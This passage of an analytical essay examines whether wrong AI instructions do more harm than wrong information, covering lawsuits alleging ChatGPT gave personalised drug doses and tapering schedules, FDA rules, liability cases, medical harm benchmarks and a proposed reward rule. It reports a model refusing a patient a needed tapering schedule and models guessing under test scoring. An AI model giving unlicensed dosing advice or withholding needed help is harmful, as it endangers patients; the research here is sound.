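| David Rosenthal, from Washington state | Helped him choose medicines, gave him doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor |
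| The family of a man who died of an overdose | Recommended doses and combinations of drugs to suit the experience he wanted |
| Bowen Wan's parents | Designed a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication |

The first row comes from the Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026). Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT isn't designed to replace professional health care. Rosenthal, who is suing under California law, says he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

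The other complaints also link personal advice to practising medicine. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes the phrase "granular, personally-tailored level of medical advice" from the overdose suit. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Wan's parents describe the schedule itself as practising medicine. Lawyers have a good reason to describe the conversations this way, because licensing laws often depend on whether advice is personal. These are allegations, and a court may not agree.

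If judges do agree, better accuracy might not solve OpenAI's problem. In January 2025 California's attorney general said that only humans can hold a medical licence in the state, according to Alston & Bird (2026). A chatbot that counted as practising medicine would therefore break the law even if every dose it recommended were correct. Alston & Bird also see Pennsylvania's suit against a chatbot developer as a sign that states are becoming more willing to enforce such laws against AI services.

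### Software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that helps doctors make decisions if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and published guidelines. It must support health professionals or give them recommendations. And it must let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

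The third criterion comes closest to separating informing from directing. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software fails this criterion if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive." Software that lists treatments can pass, even if it ranks them.

"Output" covers more than instructions. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease also failed the criterion, although a score describes a patient and doesn't tell the doctor to do anything. Critics complained that the guidance imposed conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

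The guidance of January 6, 2026, which the FDA reissued on January 29, is more lenient. Software that gives one specific output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear why the FDA didn't simply change its reading of the criterion, and point out that the agency can withdraw the leniency later. The FDA also deleted its statement about risk scores.

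| What the software gives a doctor | FDA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A ranked list of treatments | Exempt, if it meets the other criteria |
| One antibiotic, based on symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Not exempt, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
| The risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Not exempt, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
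| The risk of such an event in the next 24 hours | Regulated |
| An alarm for a possible stroke or sepsis | Regulated |

The last row comes from *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The two predictions in the table have the same form, and neither tells the doctor what to do, but the FDA regulates the urgent one because the doctor has little time to check it. The FDA cites *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which it says increases when people have to act quickly. In the formula for expected harm, urgency lowers *c*, the chance that someone catches the error in time.

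Experiments give less support to its preference for lists. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw one recommended treatment chose the best option at least as often as those who saw a shortlist.

Patients' own knowledge protects them less, and the exemption doesn't cover software that gives them recommendations. Whether a general chatbot is a medical device still depends on what its maker intends it for. The FDA also chooses not to enforce some of its rules for patient software.

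Under its separate guidance on wellness products, such as fitness watches, a watch can display a notification that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but the notification can't describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. Without the reason for the suggestion, wearers could also find it harder to judge whether to act on it.

### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

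Publishers usually aren't responsible for mistakes in books, even when readers' lives depend on the information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the publisher, partly under *strict liability*, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes even if the seller wasn't careless.

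A federal appeals court in California ruled against the plaintiffs. It held that strict liability applies to physical products and not to the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The judges worried that a broader rule would discourage people from publishing.

Courts had already treated aeronautical charts differently. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same appeals court considered a chart for pilots approaching the Las Vegas airport. Every figure on it was correct, but the views from above and from the side used different scales. The court accepted that the chart was a defective product, because its purpose was to let pilots understand the information at a glance.

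In the mushroom case, the judges compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. A pilot uses a chart as a tool, with little time to question it. But the mushroom hunters had used their book in much the same way, so the difference is less clear for readers than for publishers. The judges also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might count as a product. A chatbot has features of both a book and a tool, since it writes prose but can also produce a dosage or a command for one person to use immediately.

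### What the rules depend on

Rewording an output would rarely change the result under any of these rules. A broker who wrote "This share is ideal for someone like you" instead of "Buy this share" would still be recommending it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger to apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the date on his ticket, but the airline didn't give the discount for trips already taken. A Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot's message as *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless false statement, although it was phrased as an instruction. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

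Other changes matter much more. An investment tip may stop being a personal recommendation if the firm issues it to the general public. The FDA's exemption no longer applies if software sends its recommendation to a patient instead of her doctor. In English negligence law, a professional who agrees to guide more of a decision bears more responsibility. The common concerns are who took responsibility, how much the reader could be expected to rely on the output, and whether it was tailored to her.

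This supports a separate category for directives, as long as the category isn't defined by imperative verbs. It also fits the earlier test of whether an output picks out one action for the person who asked. But the match is incomplete, because financial and licensing laws often treat an instruction to the whole public as information, although it is still a directive. Grant Thornton was also liable for a wrong statement about accounting, because it knew which decision depended on the answer.

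The rules are weak evidence that directive errors do more harm, because licensing laws protect lawyers' incomes as well as their clients, and the mushroom decision was partly about free speech. They do show that the two kinds of error can have different remedies, though not that those remedies reduce harm. For example, a regulator can require a broker to ask about a customer's circumstances before recommending a share, which would make little sense for a website that only lists prices.

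### Disclaimers

If responsibility depends on what a provider has taken on, a provider may try to escape it by adding a disclaimer. A chatbot could give the kidney patient a dose and then add, "This is general information, not medical advice." If that were enough, the distinction between advice and information would reward providers for careful labelling without making the patient any safer.

Under some laws, a disclaimer can keep software from counting as the unlicensed practice of law. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, was practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature changed the definition to exclude such software, provided it carried a clear, prominent disclaimer that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then threw out the ruling, although the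 program still did exactly what it had done before.

English courts have treated disclaimers differently depending on who relied on the statement. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency relied on a bank's reference for a client, which the bank had given "without responsibility". The client failed, and the disclaimer protected the bank. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a woman bought a modest house after a valuer reported that it needed no essential repairs, and a chimney later collapsed. The valuer had also disclaimed responsibility, but the House of Lords found the disclaimer unreasonable. Lord Griffiths considered, among other things, whether the buyer could realistically have got advice elsewhere, given the cost and time.

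His question applies well to chatbots, because a disclaimer protects users only if they can act on it, and users of New York City's chatbot couldn't act on its warning. American brokers can't use a disclaimer to escape their duties if a customer would reasonably see the message as a recommendation.

A warning can also disappear during a long conversation. ChatGPT at first told Scott Winters to see a physician, but the suit alleges that it later dropped this advice, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the complaint also alleges that safety disclaimers became less common over time. If so, Winters saw fewer warnings as he came to rely on ChatGPT more.

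Ignoring disclaimers altogether would also be a mistake, because a disclaimer can protect a patient when it replaces a dose. From "I can't tell whether this is safe with your kidney disease, so ask a pharmacist before taking any," the patient learns what the chatbot can't determine and who could catch the error. If the same sentence appeared under "Take 400 mg," she would have two conflicting instructions, and the dose is the easier one to follow.

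## What current evaluations measure and miss

Factuality benchmarks usually mark each response correct or incorrect and report the overall error rate, as Wang (2026) explains in *ERRORQUAKE*. This method doesn't distinguish dangerous instructions from harmless slips. Developers could catch more dangerous instructions before release if their tests separated the two.

Suppose two models each get 50 out of 1,000 benchmark questions wrong. One gives the wrong date for 50 battles. The other gives the wrong date for 49 battles and tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a heart drug. Both have an error rate of 5% because the benchmark estimates only *p*, the chance of an error, in the formula for expected harm. It doesn't measure how much harm the error could do or whether anyone would act on it.

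### Different errors at the same accuracy

Wang tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 10,000 questions in eight subjects, including law, finance and history. AI judges scored each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented).

Models with nearly the same error rate could differ a lot in how bad their errors were. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 60.7% of the time and Qwen3-Next-80B 59.2%. But Llama made what Wang calls a major error, a score of 3 or more, on about 39 of 4,000 questions, compared with about 13 for Qwen.

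Wang's main measure is a slope, *b*, taken from the study of earthquakes. It describes how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe. If *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. Wang reports that when people scored the answers, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. However, the human study the paper describes covers only 519 answers from 15 models, so the count based on AI judges, 31 pairs, is safer to rely on.

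The slope is also a poor guide to how many serious errors to expect, and a developer would learn more from the rate of major errors. In Wang's clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B have almost identical error rates but slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. DeepSeek's lower slope would lead a reader to expect its errors to be severe more often, but both models made about 4,260 major errors per million questions.

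Wang's scale measures how false an answer is, not how much harm it could do. An invented book can score 4, although someone who looks for it may lose only a few minutes. An answer about a drug that gets only the dose wrong could score 1, the level for a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer.

Even a perfect scale of harm would not measure actionability. It would give the same score to falsely telling a kidney patient that ibuprofen is safe for her as to telling her to take it, although the false statement leaves her more to decide.

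### Grading each recommended action

NOHARM, a medical benchmark, grades the actions a doctor would take by following an AI's advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *First, do NOHARM* and revised it in 2026. They chose 100 cases, across ten specialties, from real messages in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice about a patient. They changed details to protect patients' privacy and sometimes added missing information. They also made 1,000 variants by changing details that should not affect the advice.

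For each case, eight language models suggested good and bad actions, such as ordering a test or starting an antibiotic. After the researchers merged similar suggestions, 4,249 actions remained. Three physicians independently rated each one from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Physicians' judgment | When an answer contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do this | If it leaves the action out (omission) |
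| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Never |
| 1 to 3 | The doctor should not do this | If it recommends the action (commission) |

The further a rating is from the middle, the more severe the error. A rating of 1 or 9 marks a severe error only if all three physicians agreed that the harm could be severe.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and consulting her oncologist, and the grading program found no errors in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended another infusion with extra precautions. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

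NOHARM's main score combines precision, the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that it recommends. Both measures weight mild errors at 1, moderate errors at 8 and severe errors at 24. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights don't imply that a severe error harms a patient 24 times as much as a mild one.

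Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, with weights of 24, 8 and 1. A model that recommends only the least important one has perfect precision, because everything it recommends is appropriate. But its recall is 1/33, or 3%, and its combined score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.06 out of 1. Another model recommends the actions weighted 24 and 1, misses the one weighted 8, and adds a mildly inappropriate action, which is an error of commission. Its combined score is 0.85.

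Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

#### What the harm rates assume

These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. In the formula, that means setting *a*, follow-through, to 1 and *c*, the chance of catching an error, to 0. Real doctors behave differently. In a randomised study by the same researchers, 101 physicians wrote plans for some of the cases, with and without AI. AI improved their plans, but they often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. They would have done better than GPT-5.4 if they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans.

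The share of omissions also depends partly on how models phrase their advice, because the grading program often counted an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. For example, "A urine culture would identify the bacteria" might be counted as an omission when "Order a urine culture" would not. A test that rewards explicit instructions this way can't show whether descriptions are safer.

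NOHARM also does not fully solve the problem of wrong doses. It gives half credit to an answer that names the right drug but a different dose or duration. That is reasonable for a small difference, but a tenfold overdose could also get half credit unless the list of inappropriate actions includes it.

### Why omissions have to count

A model that never recommended anything would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only wrong directives. On NOHARM's cases, the same model would do worse than every system Wu and colleagues tested.

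*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored harm from commission (on a scale of 0 to 3) and harm from omission (0 to 4) separately in 60 medical scenarios. Of six models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest average harm from commission, 0.09, but the second-highest from omission, 1.13.

Blank answers explain much of GPT-5.2's omission score. It returned nothing in 18 of its 125 graded answers, and each blank got the maximum score for omission. Without the blanks, its average was 0.64, the lowest of the six models. In the main set of 3,600 answers, almost all the blanks came from models reaching their length limit, so they were technical failures rather than signs of caution. Blank answers would have been rated perfectly safe on a test that counted only errors of commission.

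*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five AI judges to score answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, and excluded 151 blank answers out of 3,000. The resulting scores show how harmful the written answers are, but they omit cases where a person who needed help would have received none. A benchmark should report results both with and without blank answers.

A model that answers but withholds an instruction is harder to judge. In one of Gringras's cases, a patient takes alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, and only ten days of pills are left. Claude Opus 4.6 explained the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but in all five answers it refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule every time.

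The grader gave each refusal 2 out of 4 for omission. That score is debatable, because Gringras's reference answer describes ten days as too short to reduce the dose safely, and no guideline supports the schedule it gives. But this patient will run out of pills whatever the model does, so refusing has risks too. A fair test has to compare the risks of an instruction with the risks of what the patient would do without it.

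### How well graders agree on harm

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, tested 12 models on 100 invented eye cases, both alone and in three groups of four. In each group, every model answered the case and ranked the group's answers, and then one model wrote a joint answer. The joint answers were harmful less often. For the leading commercial models, the share of harmful answers fell from 22.5% when they worked alone to 10.0% when they worked as a group.

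Omissions alone accounted for 60.4% of the groups' harmful answers, compared with 44.5% for single models. The higher share doesn't mean that the groups left out more, so the table converts both shares into percentages of all answers.

| Type of answer | Single models | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only because of an omission | 13.8% | 9.7% |
| Harmful because of commission, or both | 17.2% | 6.3% |

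Models working in groups made fewer harmful omissions than models working alone, but their other harmful errors fell much more, so omissions made up a larger share of the harmful errors that remained. A developer who looked only at that share could wrongly conclude that working in groups had made the models too cautious.

Those ratings of harm are less reliable than the ratings of accuracy. Misaghi and colleagues had two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini, grade all 1,500 answers, and measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The table also includes two comparisons between physicians.

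| Graders | What they graded | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges (Misaghi and colleagues) | Whether the diagnosis was correct | 0.856 |
| Two AI judges (Misaghi and colleagues) | Whether the answer was harmful | 0.599 |
| Two AI judges (Misaghi and colleagues) | How severe the harm was | 0.369 |
| Physicians (Wu and colleagues) | Whether an answer included a listed action | 0.784 |
| Two physicians (Gringras) | How harmful the omissions were | 0.578 |

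The physicians' figures include partial credit for near misses, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Still, graders agreed more about what an answer contained than about how much harm it could do, probably because the judges could check a diagnosis against an answer key, while rating severity meant imagining what would happen to a patient.

Graders' instructions can matter as much as who the graders are. Gringras had Claude Opus 4.6 work through a detailed checklist, while Gemini 3 Flash used a simpler scale. In 477 of the 551 answers where Claude found harm from omission, Gemini found none. Two physicians who used the simpler scale agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The simpler scale seems to have hidden many of the omissions, because it gave low harm scores to refusals that referred patients to help they could use.

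AI judges also don't always rank errors as people do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, added mistakes to image descriptions by changing one Chinese character in each. On a 100-point scale, 25 students rated descriptions with the wrong clothing colour about 16 points lower than those with the wrong age. GPT-4o rated the two almost equally. This result is a reason to check an AI judge's severity ratings against people's, although mistakes about clothes are very different from mistakes about drugs.

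Noisy severity ratings also make it harder to tell whether wrong instructions are more dangerous than wrong information, because people often ask for instructions when more is at stake. Statistically controlling for a noisy measure of the stakes removes only part of their effect. Researchers may then attribute the rest to the instructions, even if phrasing an error as an instruction makes no difference.

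### From Med-PaLM to HealthBench

By 2023, some researchers had begun to rate harm separately from accuracy. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, clinicians compared answers from Google's Med-PaLM with those from an earlier version, Flan-PaLM, and from other clinicians. Assuming that people might act on the answers, they estimated how likely and how severe any harm would be.

| Share of answers with | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
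|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Important information missing | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Potential for harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Med-PaLM's answers were much less likely to be harmful than Flan-PaLM's, although they contained incorrect content at least as often. They also left out less information, which may explain why they were less harmful. The small rise in incorrect content could be chance, since there were 140 questions and only one clinician rated each answer. The paper suggests testing whether harm depends on how actionable an answer is, but the raters didn't record actionability.

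In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with those of other physicians. They judged that the physician's answer could do more harm in 41.8% of comparisons and Med-PaLM 2's in 6.4%, with the rest tied. Researchers still use ratings like these. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a comparison from Kenya, models also did better than clinicians on severity of harm and missing information.

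Clinicians can also rate the action itself. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated how much harm each wrong next step could cause, from none to death, and researchers checked whether language models repeated those steps. This separates the severity of an action from the accuracy of the accompanying explanation.

OpenAI tests its own models with HealthBench and the newer HealthBench Professional. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), these benchmarks use realistic conversations and criteria written by physicians. The criteria cover accuracy, safety, communication, completeness, awareness of context, and whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should. The last criterion concerns what the model tells people to do, so a model can fail it without saying anything false.

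OpenAI reports its progress as one combined score for several health evaluations, which doesn't show how often a model gave a harmful instruction. It also monitors real health conversations, and says the share of responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This is useful evidence about informational errors, but an instruction that suits most patients but endangers the one who asked might not be counted as a factual problem.

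Even a low rate of harmful answers matters when more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes accounting for the number of users. In an example about teenagers' mental health, it estimates that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. The estimate includes how many people use each company's chatbots, so it doesn't mean that a single GPT answer is 14 times as dangerous as a Claude answer.

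### Tests in law, finance and code

Some tests outside medicine also grade the recommended action. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns people's rights in everyday life, uses an AI judge to score whether the user could do what a model recommends. It separately scores the risk of physical harm, such as injury or arrest, and of punishment by the user's family, employer or community. An answer that tells a worker to complain about her boss could therefore score badly even if it describes her rights correctly. The benchmark scores tone separately, so politeness doesn't raise the scores for the advice itself.

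In law, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes weighting errors by the risk to the user. A mistake in background information would count as low risk if it was unlikely to change what someone does. On a high-risk question, an answer that presented an unsupported deadline as settled law would get zero on one part of the score. "Tenants have 30 days to answer an eviction suit" could fail under this rule, although it describes the law and doesn't tell the tenant what to do. The proposal is closer to measuring whether an error affects a decision than whether the error is an instruction. Nobody has yet checked its risk weights against harm to real users.

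*Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a seven-point scale that covers financial harm, on which bankruptcy scores 6, losing a job 5, and a small financial loss 2. Scores also depend on how easily someone can recover, so the scale combines severity with reversibility. A large loss that a bank will refund and a smaller one that can't be recovered could get the same score, even though they call for different precautions. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses Indian financial regulations to study how the scoring method changes a model's reported performance. It argues for publishing results under several methods instead of a single number.

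A high average score can also hide bad advice. *HelpBench* (2026) tests advice on privacy, safety and security. Overall scores were high, but one response in ten scored below 65%. The criteria cover facts, relevance and tone, so a low score could mean that a model reassured someone about a scam or just that it explained something poorly.

A tester can measure harm more directly with code, by running a recommended command on a disposable copy of a project. To test `git reset --hard`, the tester would put uncommitted edits in the copy and check whether they survived. The tester would still need to decide what a real project is likely to contain, since the command is harmless if there are no edits to lose.

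### A matched-pair experiment

None of these benchmarks varies the wording of the same error and records what readers do. An experiment could do this with low-stakes decisions, where wrong advice costs participants only part of a bonus.

For example, a participant chooses between ticket A, which costs £80, and ticket B, which costs £95, for a fictional traveller who may have to cancel. All participants know that the assistant prefers the cheaper ticket if both are refundable. When the participant asks how the tickets compare, the assistant answers, "Both tickets are refundable, and ticket A is £15 cheaper." A random half of participants also see "Buy ticket A," which they could have worked out for themselves.

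The answer has the same wording whether it is right or wrong. In the wrong version, ticket A isn't refundable, and participants can find this out by opening the fare rules. The researchers would randomly vary how confident the assistant sounds ("I'm 70% sure" or "I'm 95% sure") and how much of the bonus participants lose if they choose badly.

This design measures *a* and *c*, the two parts of the formula that wording might change. It measures *a* by counting participants who set out to act by putting ticket A in the basket. It measures *c* by counting those who then catch the error, by reading the fare rules and removing a non-refundable ticket. Severity is a sum of money, so the experiment avoids unreliable ratings of harm.

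#### The regression

The main analysis would predict whether a participant finally buys the ticket that the answer favours:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂W + β₃(D × W) + β₄C + β₅S + u + v

- P is the probability of buying that ticket.
- D is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a description.
- W is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- C is the confidence that the assistant expresses.
- S is the possible loss.
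- u allows for some participants following advice more readily than others.
- v allows for some questions producing more follow-through than others.

The effect of an instruction is β₁ when the answer is right and β₁ + β₃ when it is wrong. To test whether directive force adds anything, the researchers would refit the model without the two terms that contain D and see whether it predicts people's choices significantly worse. They should also test both models on questions not used for fitting. Adding a D × S term would show whether the effect shrinks as the stakes rise.

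The coefficients can hide a difference in how well people check the two forms. In the earlier invented example, people follow 70% of correct instructions and 30% of correct descriptions. They catch 20% of the errors in instructions and 40% of those in descriptions, so they follow 56% of wrong instructions and 18% of wrong descriptions. If the other terms are ignored, β₁ would be 1.69 and β₃ only 0.06. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the small β₃ that people check both forms equally well. The study should therefore also report *a* and *c* directly.

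A study could ask 1,250 people to make eight decisions each and give each person two wrong answers, one written as an instruction and one as a description. That would produce 1,250 wrong answers of each kind, in line with the earlier estimate of the sample size. The decisions should come from a pool of perhaps 40 questions about travel, savings, phone contracts and computer files, because a result from one pair of tickets might depend on a quirk of that example.

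#### Threats to validity

Matched versions can easily differ in more ways than the researchers intended. Gringras's paired questions from patients and doctors also differed in style and in at least one clinical detail, and 14 of the 22 pairs had different reference answers. The ticket experiment changes only one sentence, but that sentence could still affect readers in several ways.

| Threat | How it could mislead | Precaution |
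|---|---|---|
| "Buy ticket A" makes the assistant sound surer that the ticket is refundable | A change in belief looks like an effect of being told | Ask a separate group how likely the ticket is to be refundable |
| People read the description as a recommendation | The effect of instructions looks too small | Ask afterwards whether the assistant recommended a ticket |
| A quarter of the answers are wrong | People become suspicious and check more than usual | Give no feedback until the end, and analyse first decisions separately |
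| Participants risk only a small bonus | They may be less careful than they would be with their health or home | Repeat the experiment with larger bonuses |
| Participants are paid to use the assistant | They may trust it less than people who chose to ask a chatbot | Repeat it with a chatbot's regular users, who agree to take part |
| The experiment ends after eight decisions | It misses harm from false beliefs that people keep | Offer similar choices a week later without the assistant |

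The last threat could reverse the result. Someone who obeys "Buy ticket A" may forget about the refund rules, while someone who worked through the description may remember the false rule and rely on it again. A second round would use the same fictional airline, and the researchers would correct the false information as soon as that round ended. If people who had read descriptions made more mistakes in that round, descriptions could be more harmful over time even if instructions caused more harm on the day.

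## Whether training should penalize wrong directives separately

Developers could make a model more careful with instructions by penalizing wrong instructions more than wrong descriptions during training. The larger the extra penalty, the more certain the model has to be before it tells someone what to do. A very large penalty would teach it to withhold useful advice.

### A reward rule

Suppose that training gives each answer one of the rewards below, where λ (lambda) is the extra penalty. The numbers are invented.

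| Answer | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1 | −1 − λ |
| Description | 0.6 | −1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

A correct description earns less than a correct instruction because the reader still has to work out what to do.

Let *q* be the chance that the model is right. On average, an instruction earns q − (1 − q)(1 + λ) and a description earns 0.6q − (1 − q). Subtracting the description's reward from the instruction's leaves 0.4q − λ(1 − q). Giving an instruction instead of a description therefore gains 0.4 if the model is right and costs λ if it is wrong, so the instruction is better when

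q > λ / (0.4 + λ)

A description is better than no answer when 0.6q is more than 1 − q, which happens when q is above 62.5%.

| Extra penalty (λ) | Best to give no answer | Best to describe | Best to instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 50% | Never | Above 50% |
| 1 | Below 62.5% | 62.5% to 71% | Above 71% |
| 3.6 | Below 62.5% | 62.5% to 90% | Above 90% |

Without an extra penalty, a model trained on this rule should give an instruction whenever the instruction is more likely to be right than wrong. Describing can be the best choice only if λ is more than two-thirds.

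Even at λ = 1, describing beats the next-best choice by at most 0.07, and training might barely pick up such a small advantage. At λ = 3.6, the advantage reaches 0.31.

The calculation uses the same q for both kinds of answer. In practice, whether an instruction is sound depends on more facts about the reader, so q is often lower for instructions. Describing is therefore the better choice more often than it would be if q were equal.

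### The case for a separate penalty

When a model answers a question about ibuprofen, it can get the facts wrong, and it can also recommend a dose when it isn't sure enough of the facts to do so. An ordinary penalty for wrong answers discourages both errors but treats a recommendation as no riskier than a description. An extra penalty for wrong directives targets the decision to recommend.

A separate penalty also gives the model a reason to ask questions. Suppose again that five in every 100 people who ask about ibuprofen have advanced kidney disease and haven't mentioned it. An immediate "Take 400 mg" is right 95% of the time and scores 0.9 − 0.05λ on average. If the model asks about kidney disease first, it can give everyone the right instruction. Suppose the inconvenience of the question lowers the score by 0.1, to 0.9. Asking and answering immediately then score the same when λ is 0,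 but asking scores higher for any λ above 0.

For this to work, the program or person scoring the answer has to know about the kidney disease even though the model doesn't. Training prompts would need to come with facts about the user that the model can't see but could learn by asking.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many existing tests instead encourage models to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students guessing in an exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

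"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with made-up facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the test's instructions. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). Answering then pays only if the model's chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. (For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

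The reward rule above uses the same reasoning but adds a third option. Someone who asks "How much should I take?" can get a dose, an explanation or no answer. Kalai and colleagues score right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and they acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish larger errors from smaller ones.

One piece of their advice that would also apply to instructions is to tell the model the confidence threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others, but a model that is told the threshold can adjust to it. A developer could write, "Recommend a specific action only if you are more than 90% sure that it suits this person."

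The other approach is to change the main benchmarks instead of adding a specialised test. If developers compete mostly on tests that reward guessing, one extra test of harmful instructions may have little influence. The argument for this approach rests on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, so it doesn't establish how much a model trained this way would improve.

### Training for calibrated confidence

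A 90% confidence threshold protects people only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model with good calibration is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of a group of instructions, but only 80% of them are right. With λ = 3.6, the model would give the instructions, because 95% is above the 90% threshold. The instructions would earn −0.12 on average, while descriptions would have earned 0.28.

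Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can get worse during training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it had learned to predict text. They contrast this with later training, after which models may be less well calibrated.

One way to train calibration is to have the model state its confidence and penalise the squared difference between that number and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Stating 70% gives the lowest average penalty, so the model has no incentive to overstate or understate its confidence. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) as an example of work on training models to reason about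 their uncertainty.

Calibration wouldn't replace a penalty for wrong instructions. A perfectly calibrated model trained with λ = 0 would still tell a patient to take a drug when it estimated only a 55% chance that the drug was safe for her. It might also report that estimate, which would help if she took it into account. Calibration makes the model's estimate of q, the probability that the instruction is right, reliable. The penalty weight λ determines how high q must be before the model makes a recommendation.

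### Counting the same error twice

Critics could object that a wrong instruction usually comes from a factual mistake that training already penalises. If the model loses a point for "Ibuprofen is safe for people with advanced kidney disease," taking off two points for "Take 400 mg" seems to punish the same mistake again.

This is a problem if a program scores every sentence separately. With λ = 1, an answer containing both sentences would lose three points, and the model could recover one point by leaving out its reasoning. Readers would then be less likely to spot the mistake. Scoring each answer once, as the reward rule does, avoids this.

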